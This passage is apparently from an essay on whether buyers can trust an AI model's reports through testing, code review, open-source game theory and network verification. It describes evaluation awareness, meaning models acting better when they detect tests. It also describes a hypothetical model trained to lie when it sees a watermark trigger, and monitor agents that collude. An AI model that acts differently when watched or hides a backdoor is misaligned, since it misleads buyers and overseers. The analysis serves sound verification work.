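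The score for how much the messages revealed is 1 if a message shows which twentieth of the range contains the state and 0 if it shows nothing. The table averages the models under the first three prompts. It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Score in equilibrium | Score of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
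| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed nearly everything by reporting the state plus their bias. With a state of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, the typical message was "0.52". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the sum. Telling a model to maximise its payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

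The harm from this exaggeration depends on whether the receiver knows the policy. A receiver who knows it subtracts 0.12 and chooses 0.40, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. A receiver who believes the report chooses 0.52, as the sender wanted.

The results do not show that the models would avoid deception when it benefits them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that when the receiver has learned the sender's habits, the sender loses less by revealing everything than by reporting only intervals. At a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss is 0.014 with full revelation and 0.050 with two intervals. The experiment did not test a case like the inspection example, where the seller gains by being vague.

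One of the added prompts told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%. The other two reasoning models did so less often, and the four older models almost never did. This extra fact changed some models' policies a great deal, whereas an instruction to maximise payoffs had changed almost nothing. A buyer who has measured a model's policy under one prompt therefore cannot safely assume it holds under another.

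#### How the first analysis misread the messages

The messages were text, so the researchers needed software to turn each one into the action a sensible receiver would take. One version represented each message as an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures a sentence's meaning. Embeddings do not preserve the value of a numeral such as "0.0592", so this version made messages that revealed nearly everything look meaningless.

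The main version of the analysis fitted a straight line between the first number in each message and the state. This worked for bare numbers but failed when the prompt mentioned intervals. The software read "Interval 7" as 7.0 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the analysis found only two intervals and a score of 0.17. After the researchers gave each type of message its own rule, they found six intervals and a score of 0.54.

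A second mistake skewed the result in the same direction. The method for counting intervals penalized each additional one so heavily that it could never find more than two. No check within the analysis revealed the misread messages. The researchers then added a test that involved no fitting, in which they searched the text for intervals that matched the theory.

The inspection example avoids this problem because its only messages are "sound" and "unsound". If the AI instead wrote a paragraph about each machine, the buyer would have to decide which paragraphs count as the same message before she could estimate any probabilities. If she grouped them badly, an informative policy could look worthless.

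#### Do language-model advisors lack commitment?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat their models as cheap talkers. They argue that language-model advisors usually communicate after seeing the relevant input, and that these advisors cannot bind themselves to a reporting policy that outsiders have verified.

The first point doesn't separate cheap talk from persuasion, since a committed sender also sends its message after the state is known. The second point is stronger. Most of the models in the study run only on their developers' servers, so a measurement made one month may not hold the next. A measurement made on downloaded weights stays valid for that file.

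The experiment also measured only part of what the buyer needs. Each model answered once per state, at the lowest practical temperature, so the results show how messages vary with the state but not how often the same context leads to different messages. The seller's best policy depends on that randomness.

### States that nobody tested

Two hundred states were enough in that study because a single number described the state and the models followed a simple formula. Most states are more complicated. A machine described by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the seals leak or the bearings are worn, has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states. Testing each one 100 times would take about 105 million runs.

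The buyer needs far fewer trials to estimate her average risk. If she draws unsound machines at random from the kind the seller offers, 100 trials estimate the overall rate of false reports equally well whether there are two states or a million. The number of states matters when she cares about one particular kind of machine. Suppose the model always reports "sound" for one brand, which makes up 1% of all machines. This barely changes the overall rate, and only about one trial in 100 would involve that brand. But the report is worthless to a buyer of that brand, and she should decline.

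Rarer exceptions are even harder to find. If the model misbehaves for just one of the 1,048,576 combinations and all are equally likely, 10,000 random trials have about a 1% chance of including it. She would need more than three million trials for a 95% chance.

A model that shows no failures in testing may still fail at a low rate. If a failure has probability f on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. That bound is 3% after 100 trials and 0.03% after 10,000. A 3% rate is excellent for the buyer of one machine, because her posterior after "sound" would be at least 0.93. But even a 0.03% rate would allow 300 failures in a million reports, which would matter if each failure were a disaster rather than a bad purchase.

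### When the test differs from the sale

All these calculations assume that the buyer's test contexts resemble the seller's. If they don't, she is averaging the model's behaviour over the wrong contexts. Suppose the model calls 20% of unsound machines "sound" when the photographs are clear and 60% when they are dim. A buyer who tests it on clear photographs finds a rate close to 0.2, and more trials with clear photographs only make her more confident in that figure. But if the seller takes dim photographs, the correct posterior after "sound" is 0.42, and she should decline to buy.

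Developers meet the same problem when they test their own models. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests published with it, OpenAI described a pilot check that used real conversations. It took users' conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, had the new model replace the last reply, and used software to label the results. OpenAI called the estimates imperfect, partly because the mix of conversations changes over time and partly because the original conditions are hard to recreate faithfully.

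A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, uses the term "alignment evaluation awareness" for the question of whether a model acts better because it has worked out that its alignment is being evaluated. It treats this as one form of metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight from outside its task. Reading the model's written reasoning may not be enough to catch this, because such reasoning may stop appearing there in a readable form.

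Recent models show more signs of evaluation awareness. In September 2026, OpenAI named it among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists among the main findings of OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without saying so.

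These findings concern general-purpose models, and a small model trained only to inspect machines may have little ability to recognise a test. If a model can recognise tests, the buyer cannot solve the problem with a larger sample. Suppose the model calls 10% of unsound machines "sound" in tests and 60% in real sales. After 10,000 trials on unsound machines, her 95% upper bound on this error rate would be about 10.5%, far below the 60% she faces in a real sale.

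A buyer who has the weights can run tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, if she can get real contexts. If the seller gave her the complete inputs from past sales, including prompts and photographs, she could run them through her own copy and compare the reports with what later happened to the machines. The seller would have to provide all of the inputs or a random selection, because otherwise it could pick the ones on which the model did well.

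A seller could also build in the difference on purpose, by training the model to report truthfully unless a photograph carries the dealer's watermark, and to always report "sound" when it does. The buyer would never discover this by testing her own photographs, however many she used. To find the rule by sampling, she would have to guess that the watermark mattered, but she might find it without a watermarked photograph by inspecting the network's internals.

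## Can the policy be read from source code?

The watermark rule that testing would miss takes up one line in an ordinary program, where any reader would see it. Suppose the seller wrote its reporting policy as code:

```
if the photograph shows the dealer's watermark: report "sound"
else if the machine is sound: report "sound"
else: report "sound" with probability 3/7, otherwise "unsound"
```

A buyer who reads this code learns that q is exactly 3/7, whereas 10,000 trials would only let her estimate it to within about one percentage point. She also learns that this value doesn't apply to watermarked photographs. The code doesn't show how the seller finds out whether a machine is sound, so she still has to ask about the inspection.

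### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what anyone can learn from a program's code. It concerns questions about what a program does, as opposed to how its author wrote it. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no single method can answer it correctly for every program.

No checker can determine, for every reporting program, whether it ever labels an unsound machine "sound". Suppose one could. For any program A, we could write a reporting program that responds to an unsound machine by running A and then, if A finishes, reporting "sound". This new program labels an unsound machine "sound" exactly when A finishes, so the checker would reveal whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

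The buyer, however, needs to understand only one program, and she can easily understand the three lines above. She can also use a method that sometimes fails to reach an answer, and decline to buy when it fails. The seller then has a reason to write code that her method can analyze.

The theorem also doesn't apply to programs that accept a finite range of inputs and always stop within a fixed number of steps, because a checker could in principle run them on every input. For the machine described by 20 yes-or-no facts, that means about a million runs, which take a computer seconds if the program is simple. But the number of possible photographs with a million pixels in 256 shades of grey is more than two million digits long, so to check a program that reads them, the buyer has to reason about how the code works.

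### Engine software that recognised a test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of evading emissions tests with software that worked much like the watermark rule. Regulators test a car on rollers and make it follow a standard, public timetable of speeds. When Volkswagen's software detected that a car was not following a known timetable, it turned down some emission controls. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

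Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) worked out the details in *How They Did It* without the source code. They used firmware images, the finished programs that run on an engine's control computer, and technical documents from Bosch, the computer's maker. Car-tuning enthusiasts had been trading these documents online.

The software had a variable innocuously named "acoustic condition", which was 1 during a test and 0 in normal driving. The software set it to 1 when the engine started if temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits, then tracked how far and for how long the car had travelled. Later versions contained seven pairs of curves, each setting a lower and upper limit on distance at every moment, and several pairs closely matched an official test. Once the car had gone outside each of the seven pairs at least once, the variable became 0 and the engine used different settings for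 fuel injection and exhaust gas recirculation.

Contag and colleagues then automated the search. Their tool searched for code that looks up the same time on two curves and checks whether a third value lies between the results. It found a potential cheating device in 406 of 926 firmware images. In 247 of them, an automatic check confirmed that the "acoustic condition" affected the exhaust recirculation settings.

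The tool detected only the kind of device it was built to detect. The Fiat 500X had a simpler one, which cleaned the car's nitrogen-oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, about the length of a standard test. This device did not use curves, so Contag and colleagues had to find it by hand.

The code alone did not determine what a car would do. Bosch appears to have written all of it, and the carmakers adapted it to each model by setting constants, such as the 1,600 seconds and the points on the curves. In six images for the Volkswagen Amarok from April 2013, the test-detection code was present but deactivated. Someone who had the code without the constants could not have distinguished these cars from the ones set up to cheat.

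AI has since made it much easier to recover source code from finished programs. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, October 2026) reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, October 2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because they can automatically check the result against the original. A seller that distributes a finished program can therefore no longer count on keeping its code secret, although code that runs only on the seller's servers still can't be recovered this way.

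### A breathalyser's code in court

Reviewers had access to the source code of a breath-testing device in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), a New Jersey Supreme Court case. Twenty people accused of drunk driving had challenged the device, the Alcotest 7110, whose printed report can be enough to convict a driver. After four months of testimony, the court sent the case back so that the defendants could have the code examined. An order in the case limited the review to two versions of the software and to whether they analysed, recorded and reported breath tests reliably.

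The Alcotest measures each breath sample twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. It takes two samples, and a third if the first two disagree too much. The review found one error that could produce a wrong result. Three samples give six readings, but the programmer had reserved space for only four, which could corrupt the second fuel-cell reading. If that reading was the lowest, the device left it out and reported the next lowest, which overstated the driver's blood alcohol. An expert for Draeger, the manufacturer, identified the error. Each report also listed all six readings, which allowed the court to have past results corrected.

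Neither of the independent experts who evaluated the code noticed another feature, which became known only when Draeger's programmer revealed it. Fuel cells react more slowly as they age, so their readings come out too low. If the device detected this while checking itself against a solution of known strength, the software raised later fuel-cell readings by up to a quarter of their difference from the infrared readings. Draeger had advertised the two measurements as independent, but this adjustment meant they were not entirely independent.

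The court accepted the adjustment as scientifically sound. It also found no sign of other hidden commands, partly because the device measured known solutions accurately. Passing such checks is good evidence against an accidental fault, but software can be written to behave differently during them, as Volkswagen's was during its tests. The Alcotest runs the checks itself, so its software could easily do this.

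Readers of the code also disagreed about its quality. The defendants' expert counted thousands of programming errors. The state and Draeger dismissed most of them as matters of style, and the court agreed.

The court ordered safeguards that correspond roughly to the three parts of commitment. Only the manufacturer may change the software, which comes close to keeping it fixed. The state must give the public detailed notice of each revision, which helps make the software known. Every report must also show the software version that produced it, which gives a defendant some evidence about whether the device followed the code the experts had reviewed.

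### When the code only loads a model

People had written out the rules in the engine software and the Alcotest. If the seller's AI is a trained model, the code around it can be very short:

```
load the weights
compute the probability of "sound" from the photographs
report "sound" with that probability, otherwise "unsound"
```

These lines are the same for a truthful model, a model that follows the 3/7 policy and a model that always reports "sound", with or without a watermark rule. The weights play the same part as the carmakers' constants, but a single weight lacks the unit and documented purpose that 1,600 seconds has.

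Twitter's recommendation code, published in March 2023, combined written rules with trained models. To rank posts, it multiplied the predicted probability of each reaction by the points assigned to that reaction and added up the results. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics cites former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen's reading of the formula, in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75.

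Suppose a post has a 10% chance of a like, which counts as 0.5 retweets, and a 1% chance of an answered reply, which counts as 75. These add 0.05 and 0.75 to the post's score, for a total of 0.80. If the chance of an answered reply were 2%, the total would be 1.55. Anyone could read the value of 75 in the published files, but a trained model estimated the chance of an answered reply. The Center notes that the release lacked the model weights, the data and some key parameters.

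The formula was still informative. Arvind Narayanan's analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), points out that the formula gave a large weight to predicted negative feedback. Users could therefore improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. But platforms change these weights often, and Twitter had already updated the file once by the time Narayanan wrote.

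X, formerly Twitter, published the code of a new system on 20 January 2026. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Regular releases would help outsiders follow the policy, but would not keep it from changing. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that the new system replaces the hand-made features with the predictions of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

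An update on 15 May 2026 added what X (2026) calls a runnable end-to-end inference pipeline. Such a pipeline needs weights to run, and its output describes a user's actual feed only if it uses X's current weights. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* contrasts this code with the 2023 release, which had hundreds of hand-made features spread over many services. The newer code is mostly a single model with some software around it, so it is easier to read but explains less about why one post ranks above another.

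### Programs that read each other

Open-source game theory studies games in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's code before acting. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so without access to each other's code, both defect.

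Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe three ways in which one program can use another's code. The simplest, which Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, is to compare texts. A program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 0, so neither player has a reason to switch. The scheme is fragile because one extra space would break the match.

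A program can also simulate its opponent. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Oesterheld (2019) solves this with a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's choice. The chain of simulations then eventually ends.

The remaining approach is to look for a proof. Critch and colleagues define a program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a set length and cooperates only if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

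Two copies of DUPOC cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. If the statement "both copies cooperate" had a short enough proof, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself, and a version of the theorem holds for proofs of limited length.

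CUPOD cooperates unless it finds proof that its opponent will defect. By the same reasoning, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, although its rule sounds friendlier than DUPOC's. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates in the proof system it specifies. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every valid proof into a valid proof of the same length, so the two must choose opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC must be the one that defects.

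Each of these programs is about five lines long, yet for years people who could read every line did not know what the two would do when paired. The computer-checked proofs by Duclaux and colleagues, which cover this pairing and many others, are about 159,000 lines long.

The three approaches carry over to weights to different degrees.

| Way of reading | For ordinary code | For a file of weights |
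|---|---|---|
| Comparing text | shows whether two programs are identical | works just as well, but a harmless change such as light quantisation breaks the match |
| Simulating | shows what the program does on chosen inputs | works, with all the limits of testing |
| Proving | can cover every input | possible in principle, but very hard for large networks |

Comparing text helps the buyer less than it helps the players in the prisoner's dilemma. If a program's text matches its opponent's, both follow the same rule, so the program's author knows what the match implies. The buyer has no model of her own to compare with the seller's. She has to find some other way to learn what the approved model does, and a match then shows only that her file is the same as the approved one.

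Someone inspecting the seller's model can simulate it more easily than the players can simulate each other, because the model isn't simulating her in return and so no chain of simulations starts. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a one-word verdict either, since a network scores each token in a fixed number of steps. Such a proof is difficult because there are so many weights and possible inputs.

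### Reading only part of a program

Duclaux and colleagues also extend the theory to programs that have only partial information about each other. Each program receives a list of probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the other program's code. The result is ordinary open-source game theory if the list always puts all the probability on the right program, and the original game without any code to read if the list is the same whatever the other player submits.

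Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information about a program can be as useless as none. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the first player chooses, the equilibria without randomisation have the same outcomes as in the original game. In the inspection example, if the buyer sees only the three lines that load a model, the seller can make such a replacement by loading different weights. Seeing those lines therefore doesn't commit the seller to a policy, and sales stay at zero, as they do when the buyer can't see the policy.

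Duclaux and colleagues note that testing leaves the same gap, since a program's owner can change what it does on untested inputs without detection.

They then measured how much information programs need in order to cooperate. They used eight simple programs and varied both how cautious the programs were and the transparency level, which is the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the information removes. A program with a caution of 0.8, for example, cooperates only if it thinks there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity.

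At each level of caution, full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and information based on the programs' behaviour, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 there was an equilibrium with full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread, and all of them reached full cooperation at 0.48. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 when the information came from similarities in the code. With a caution of 1, cooperation required complete transparency.

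Whether there is a single threshold depends partly on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer for their main results. Under the other answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

These results suggest that a buyer might be able to rely on a policy she understands only in part. But the programs in the experiment knew the full list of eight possible opponents and how each would behave, whereas the buyer has no such list of models. Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains to bridge the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks. They expect research on what happens inside a network to help identify the features that let other agents predict its behaviour.

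They don't regard cooperation between AI agents as necessarily good. If one AI's job is to monitor another, their cooperation may be collusion against the people who rely on the monitor. In that case, it may be safer for the agents to know less about each other.

### The dispute over transparent agents

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) suggest that computer systems could be much better than humans at making their inner workings legible and at making sophisticated conditional commitments. They apply this to private information with an example of two countries close to war. One country could avoid the war by letting inspectors verify the strength of its army, but it refuses because the inspectors would also discover where the army is vulnerable. If both countries acted through programs that could read each other, one program could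 disclose the information only if the other was bound not to exploit it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. That includes every efficient outcome. The proof assumes that players can withhold information but cannot falsify it, a condition that AI reports meet poorly. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their results as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack the abilities the proof requires.

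*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 essay, doubts that advanced AI systems will easily gain the ability to make credible commitments. Early writers on AI safety often imagined systems with compact, elegant designs that other systems could check. If advanced AI instead comes from large-scale training, the essay argues, it may be as opaque as a human brain. Different systems may also understand each other less well than people do, because people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living together. Even if a system redesigned itself to be readable, it could first have changed something in its surroundings that an inspector of its code would miss.

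The essay also considers two ways around the problem. Several systems could jointly build a much more powerful one to judge whether each will keep its agreements, though this could take more resources than the agreements are worth. Or a party could train an agent for a single negotiation and let others watch the training. The seller's inspection model is closer to the second, because it has only one narrow task.

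The essay cites a worm with 302 neurons as evidence that greater intelligence may not be enough to read a mind, since people still largely fail to predict the worm's behaviour from a map of its connections. A commenter replied that researchers know the worm's wiring but not the strength of its connections, which is like having an AI model's architecture without its weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has both and can run it, so the worm is weak evidence about released models.

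Another reply to the essay proposes that AI systems exchange code and simulate each other in invented situations, such as one that offers a chance to betray the other. This is a form of testing, so it could miss a rule like the watermark one. The commenter who raised the point about the worm also thinks scrutinising a large network may turn out to be easier than hiding intentions in it, and suggests that an agent could commit in advance to one particular network, for instance through a blockchain. This would prevent later changes, but the other side would still need to know what the network does.

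The essay treats the relative difficulty of hiding and detecting as a fundamental question. Volkswagen's defeat device was in cars for at least six years before regulators exposed it. Once researchers knew its structure, they could use a program to search hundreds of firmware images for it, because the rule took much the same form in each. A rule that a neural network has learned may not have a recognisable form.

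## Can the policy be read from a neural network's weights?

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate the exact probability that it reports "sound" in a given context. But the buyer's question is about many contexts at once, such as every photograph of an unsound machine, and there are far too many to check one at a time.

The reader of an ordinary program avoids this problem because one line of code can cover any number of inputs. A network has no such line. Its behaviour comes from huge numbers of weights acting together, and a single neuron usually serves several purposes. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured this in a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories. It broke the model's internal activity into features, which are recurring patterns that people can often name, and found that the strongest feature supplied, on average, only 30% of the activity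 at a neuron.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) notes that two networks can also perform equally well with very different weights. The buyer therefore can't search the weights for a known pattern, the way researchers searched engine software.

### Reading three neurons by hand

Suppose the seller's AI looks only at the length of a crack, x, which lies between 0 and 10 millimetres. It has three neurons, and each one subtracts a number from x and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative:

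a = max(0, x − 2)  b = max(0, x − 4)  c = max(0, x − 6)

The AI then computes a score, s = a − 2b + 2c, and reports "unsound" if s is above 0.5 and "sound" otherwise. (Neurons of this kind, called ReLUs, are very common in real networks.)

The buyer can see every number in this network, but no single number shows which cracks the AI lets through. To find out, she has to work through the combinations of neurons that can be above zero. Within each combination, the score is a linear function of the inputs.

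| Crack length | Neurons above zero | Score | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 mm | none | 0 | "sound" |
| 2 to 4 mm | a | x − 2 | "sound" up to 2.5 mm, then "unsound" |
| 4 to 6 mm | a, b | 6 − x | "unsound" up to 5.5 mm, then "sound" |
| 6 to 10 mm | a, b, c | x − 6 | "sound" up to 6.5 mm, then "unsound" |

The AI sensibly ignores very short cracks, but it also passes any machine with a crack between 5.5 and 6.5 mm. A buyer who tested it on cracks of 3, 5, 7 and 9 mm would get "unsound" every time. The gap comes from the way the three neurons combine, and no single neuron contains it. Changing the weight on b from −2 to −1 closes the gap.

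Three neurons have 2³ = 8 combinations of on and off, but only four can occur here because the neurons switch on in a fixed order as the crack gets longer. In general, n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a billion for 30 neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Large language models have millions of neurons.

### What a verifier can prove

A verifier is a program that does this analysis automatically. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competing verifiers, which take a network, a time limit, and a specification that sets a range of inputs and the outputs that would count as a violation. A verifier returns a counterexample, reports that none exists, or gives no answer. If the buyer asked whether any crack from 3 to 10 mm gets a score of 0.5 or less, a verifier could return 6 mm.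 For the network with the corrected weight, it would report that no such crack exists.

A specification can also limit probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the AI reports "sound" with probability at most 3/7 whenever the score for "sound" is at least 0.29 below the score for "unsound". A verifier could check that comparison over a whole range of photographs.

The number of cases to check is the obstacle, not Rice's theorem, since a network scores each token in a fixed number of steps. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But no known method finds counterexamples quickly in every network, and one that did would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that people have long tried to solve quickly.

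This result describes the worst case, and verification can be much faster in practice. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. For one property, it found proofs for 41 of the networks in about 110 hours total and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 1.5 million case splits, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. At the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes each.

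Modern verifiers save time by calculating bounds before they split the range. For the corrected three-neuron network and cracks from 3 to 10 mm, a is at least 1, b is at most 6 and c is at least 0, so the score a − b + 2c is at least −5. This bound is too loose to be useful because it combines the value of a for the shortest crack with the value of b for the longest. The best tools track how a and b depend on x (between 4 and 6 mm, for instance, a − b is always 2) and split the range only where the bounds are still too loose.

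The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The runner-up, vibecheck, answered 3,108. Two people created vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The table gives some of the winner's results.

| Network | Weights | Question | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | Is the advice right over a range of positions and speeds? | 186 of 186 |
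| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Can slight changes to one or more pixels change the label? | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Can changing every pixel by up to 1/255 change the label? | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Do all points in a region around a sentence get the same label? | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Networks built to test verifiers | 1.7 million | Is there a counterexample that ordinary search would miss? | 59 of 60 |

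The last row shows that, in networks of this size, analysing the weights can find counterexamples that testing misses, which is encouraging for a buyer who worries about a hidden rule. The questions included counterexamples chosen because standard search methods have trouble finding them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these and gave only one wrong answer.

The results for transformers are more relevant to language models, which usually have the same architecture. These transformers are about 100,000 times smaller than a language model with 7 billion weights, yet the winner left 77 of the 200 questions about them unanswered. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it got ten answers wrong elsewhere. The test's designers had filtered out most of the questions that had a counterexample, so the test was unlikely to expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs.

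A seller could also make its network harder to verify without changing its reports. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network into one that computes the same outputs but takes more work to analyse. In a benchmark of 120 questions made with Relusplitter, the top two verifiers still answered every question, but the fifth-placed verifier answered only 78%.

The buyer has another problem besides size. Most of these image questions cover small changes to one picture, but she wants to know about all photographs of unsound machines, and nobody can describe that set as a range of pixel values. Some of the benchmarks get around this by attaching a second network that generates images. In one, four numbers describe a taxiing aircraft's position, heading and surroundings. The generator turns them into a camera image, which a controller uses to steer. Nine tools answered all 60 questions about the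 combined network. In the inspection example, a generator would stand in for O, the part of the reporting policy that leads from the machine's condition to a context. The proof would then cover only the photographs the generator can produce.

The sentence classifier has a similar limitation. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies each list.

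Verifiers also mostly treat arithmetic as exact, although computers round. Ladner and colleagues warn that counterexamples very close to the boundary can appear or disappear depending on which software runs the network. The seller's 3/7 policy lies on such a boundary.

### Proofs that start from an explanation

This kind of verifier looks for any violation, but a buyer can accept some errors if they are rare enough. Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on a network's average accuracy, and used an understanding of how the network works to shorten the proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. Because the program calculates the bound from the actual weights, the bound is true even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be too weak to be useful.

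Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The task has only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying them all.

Gross and colleagues then worked out what the networks had learned. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention sets how much each token in the context contributes to the result. These networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copied the number that received the most. Since the order in which the numbers appeared hardly mattered, a proof could skip most of the inputs.

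The table shows how much shorter the proofs became and the accuracy they could still guarantee. The last column applies each guarantee to the inspection example, treating it as the AI's accuracy on unsound machines and assuming the AI always passes sound ones.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Buyer's posterior after "sound" is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.00 |
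| Use the network's overall structure | 34 million | 95.3% | 0.90 |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 0.59 |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% | 0.40 |

The buyer would accept any of the first three proofs, because each keeps her posterior above 0.5. So a loose proof is good enough if the AI is honest enough, but it is more of a problem for a seller who wants to use q = 3/7. If the proof understated the AI's accuracy on unsound machines by 5 percentage points, the seller would have to lower q to about 0.38 and sell 57 machines in 100 instead of 60. With a gap of 30 points, it would sell 39.

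The shorter proofs are weaker because some parts of a network look like noise even to someone who understands the rest. A prover who doesn't know how the noise in different parts combines has to assume the worst combination, as in the useless bound of −5. Gross and colleagues found that these errors compound from one part of the network to the next, and identified this as a key obstacle.

Researchers have not yet extended proofs about a network's behavior to large models. In the first studies, people had to write each proof by hand for one model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how software could in principle construct a proof from the features it extracts from a model. In its 33-million-weight model, the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, although the bounds were informative within a single layer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*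 (2026) also finds that methods based on proof or verification still work only on small models.

Other proofs address narrower questions. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, give a method for proving that a given piece of text fixes a model's output regardless of what text follows it, up to a set length. They tested it on a single-layer transformer. If the seller's prompt had this effect, the AI's report could not depend on any evidence after the prompt, and the buyer would know to ignore the report.

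### Putting a network's internals into words

Interpretability researchers usually accept evidence that falls short of proof. They study activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to brain activity, which is also hard to decode.

In one approach, circuit tracing, researchers divide a network's activations into features and trace how those features influence one another and the output. They can then change a feature and check whether the output changes as expected. In earlier work at Anthropic, researchers gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit", a possible rhyme, were already active before the model began the second line.

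Such an account leaves out whatever the features miss. *Interactions between crosscoder features* replaced a layer's activations in its story-writing model with a reconstruction from features. The reconstruction preserved over 90% of the layer's contribution to performance in the first layer, but only 13% in the last. An account based on one input may also fail on similar ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that two parts of a network can look identical on a single input but behave very differently when that input changes slightly.

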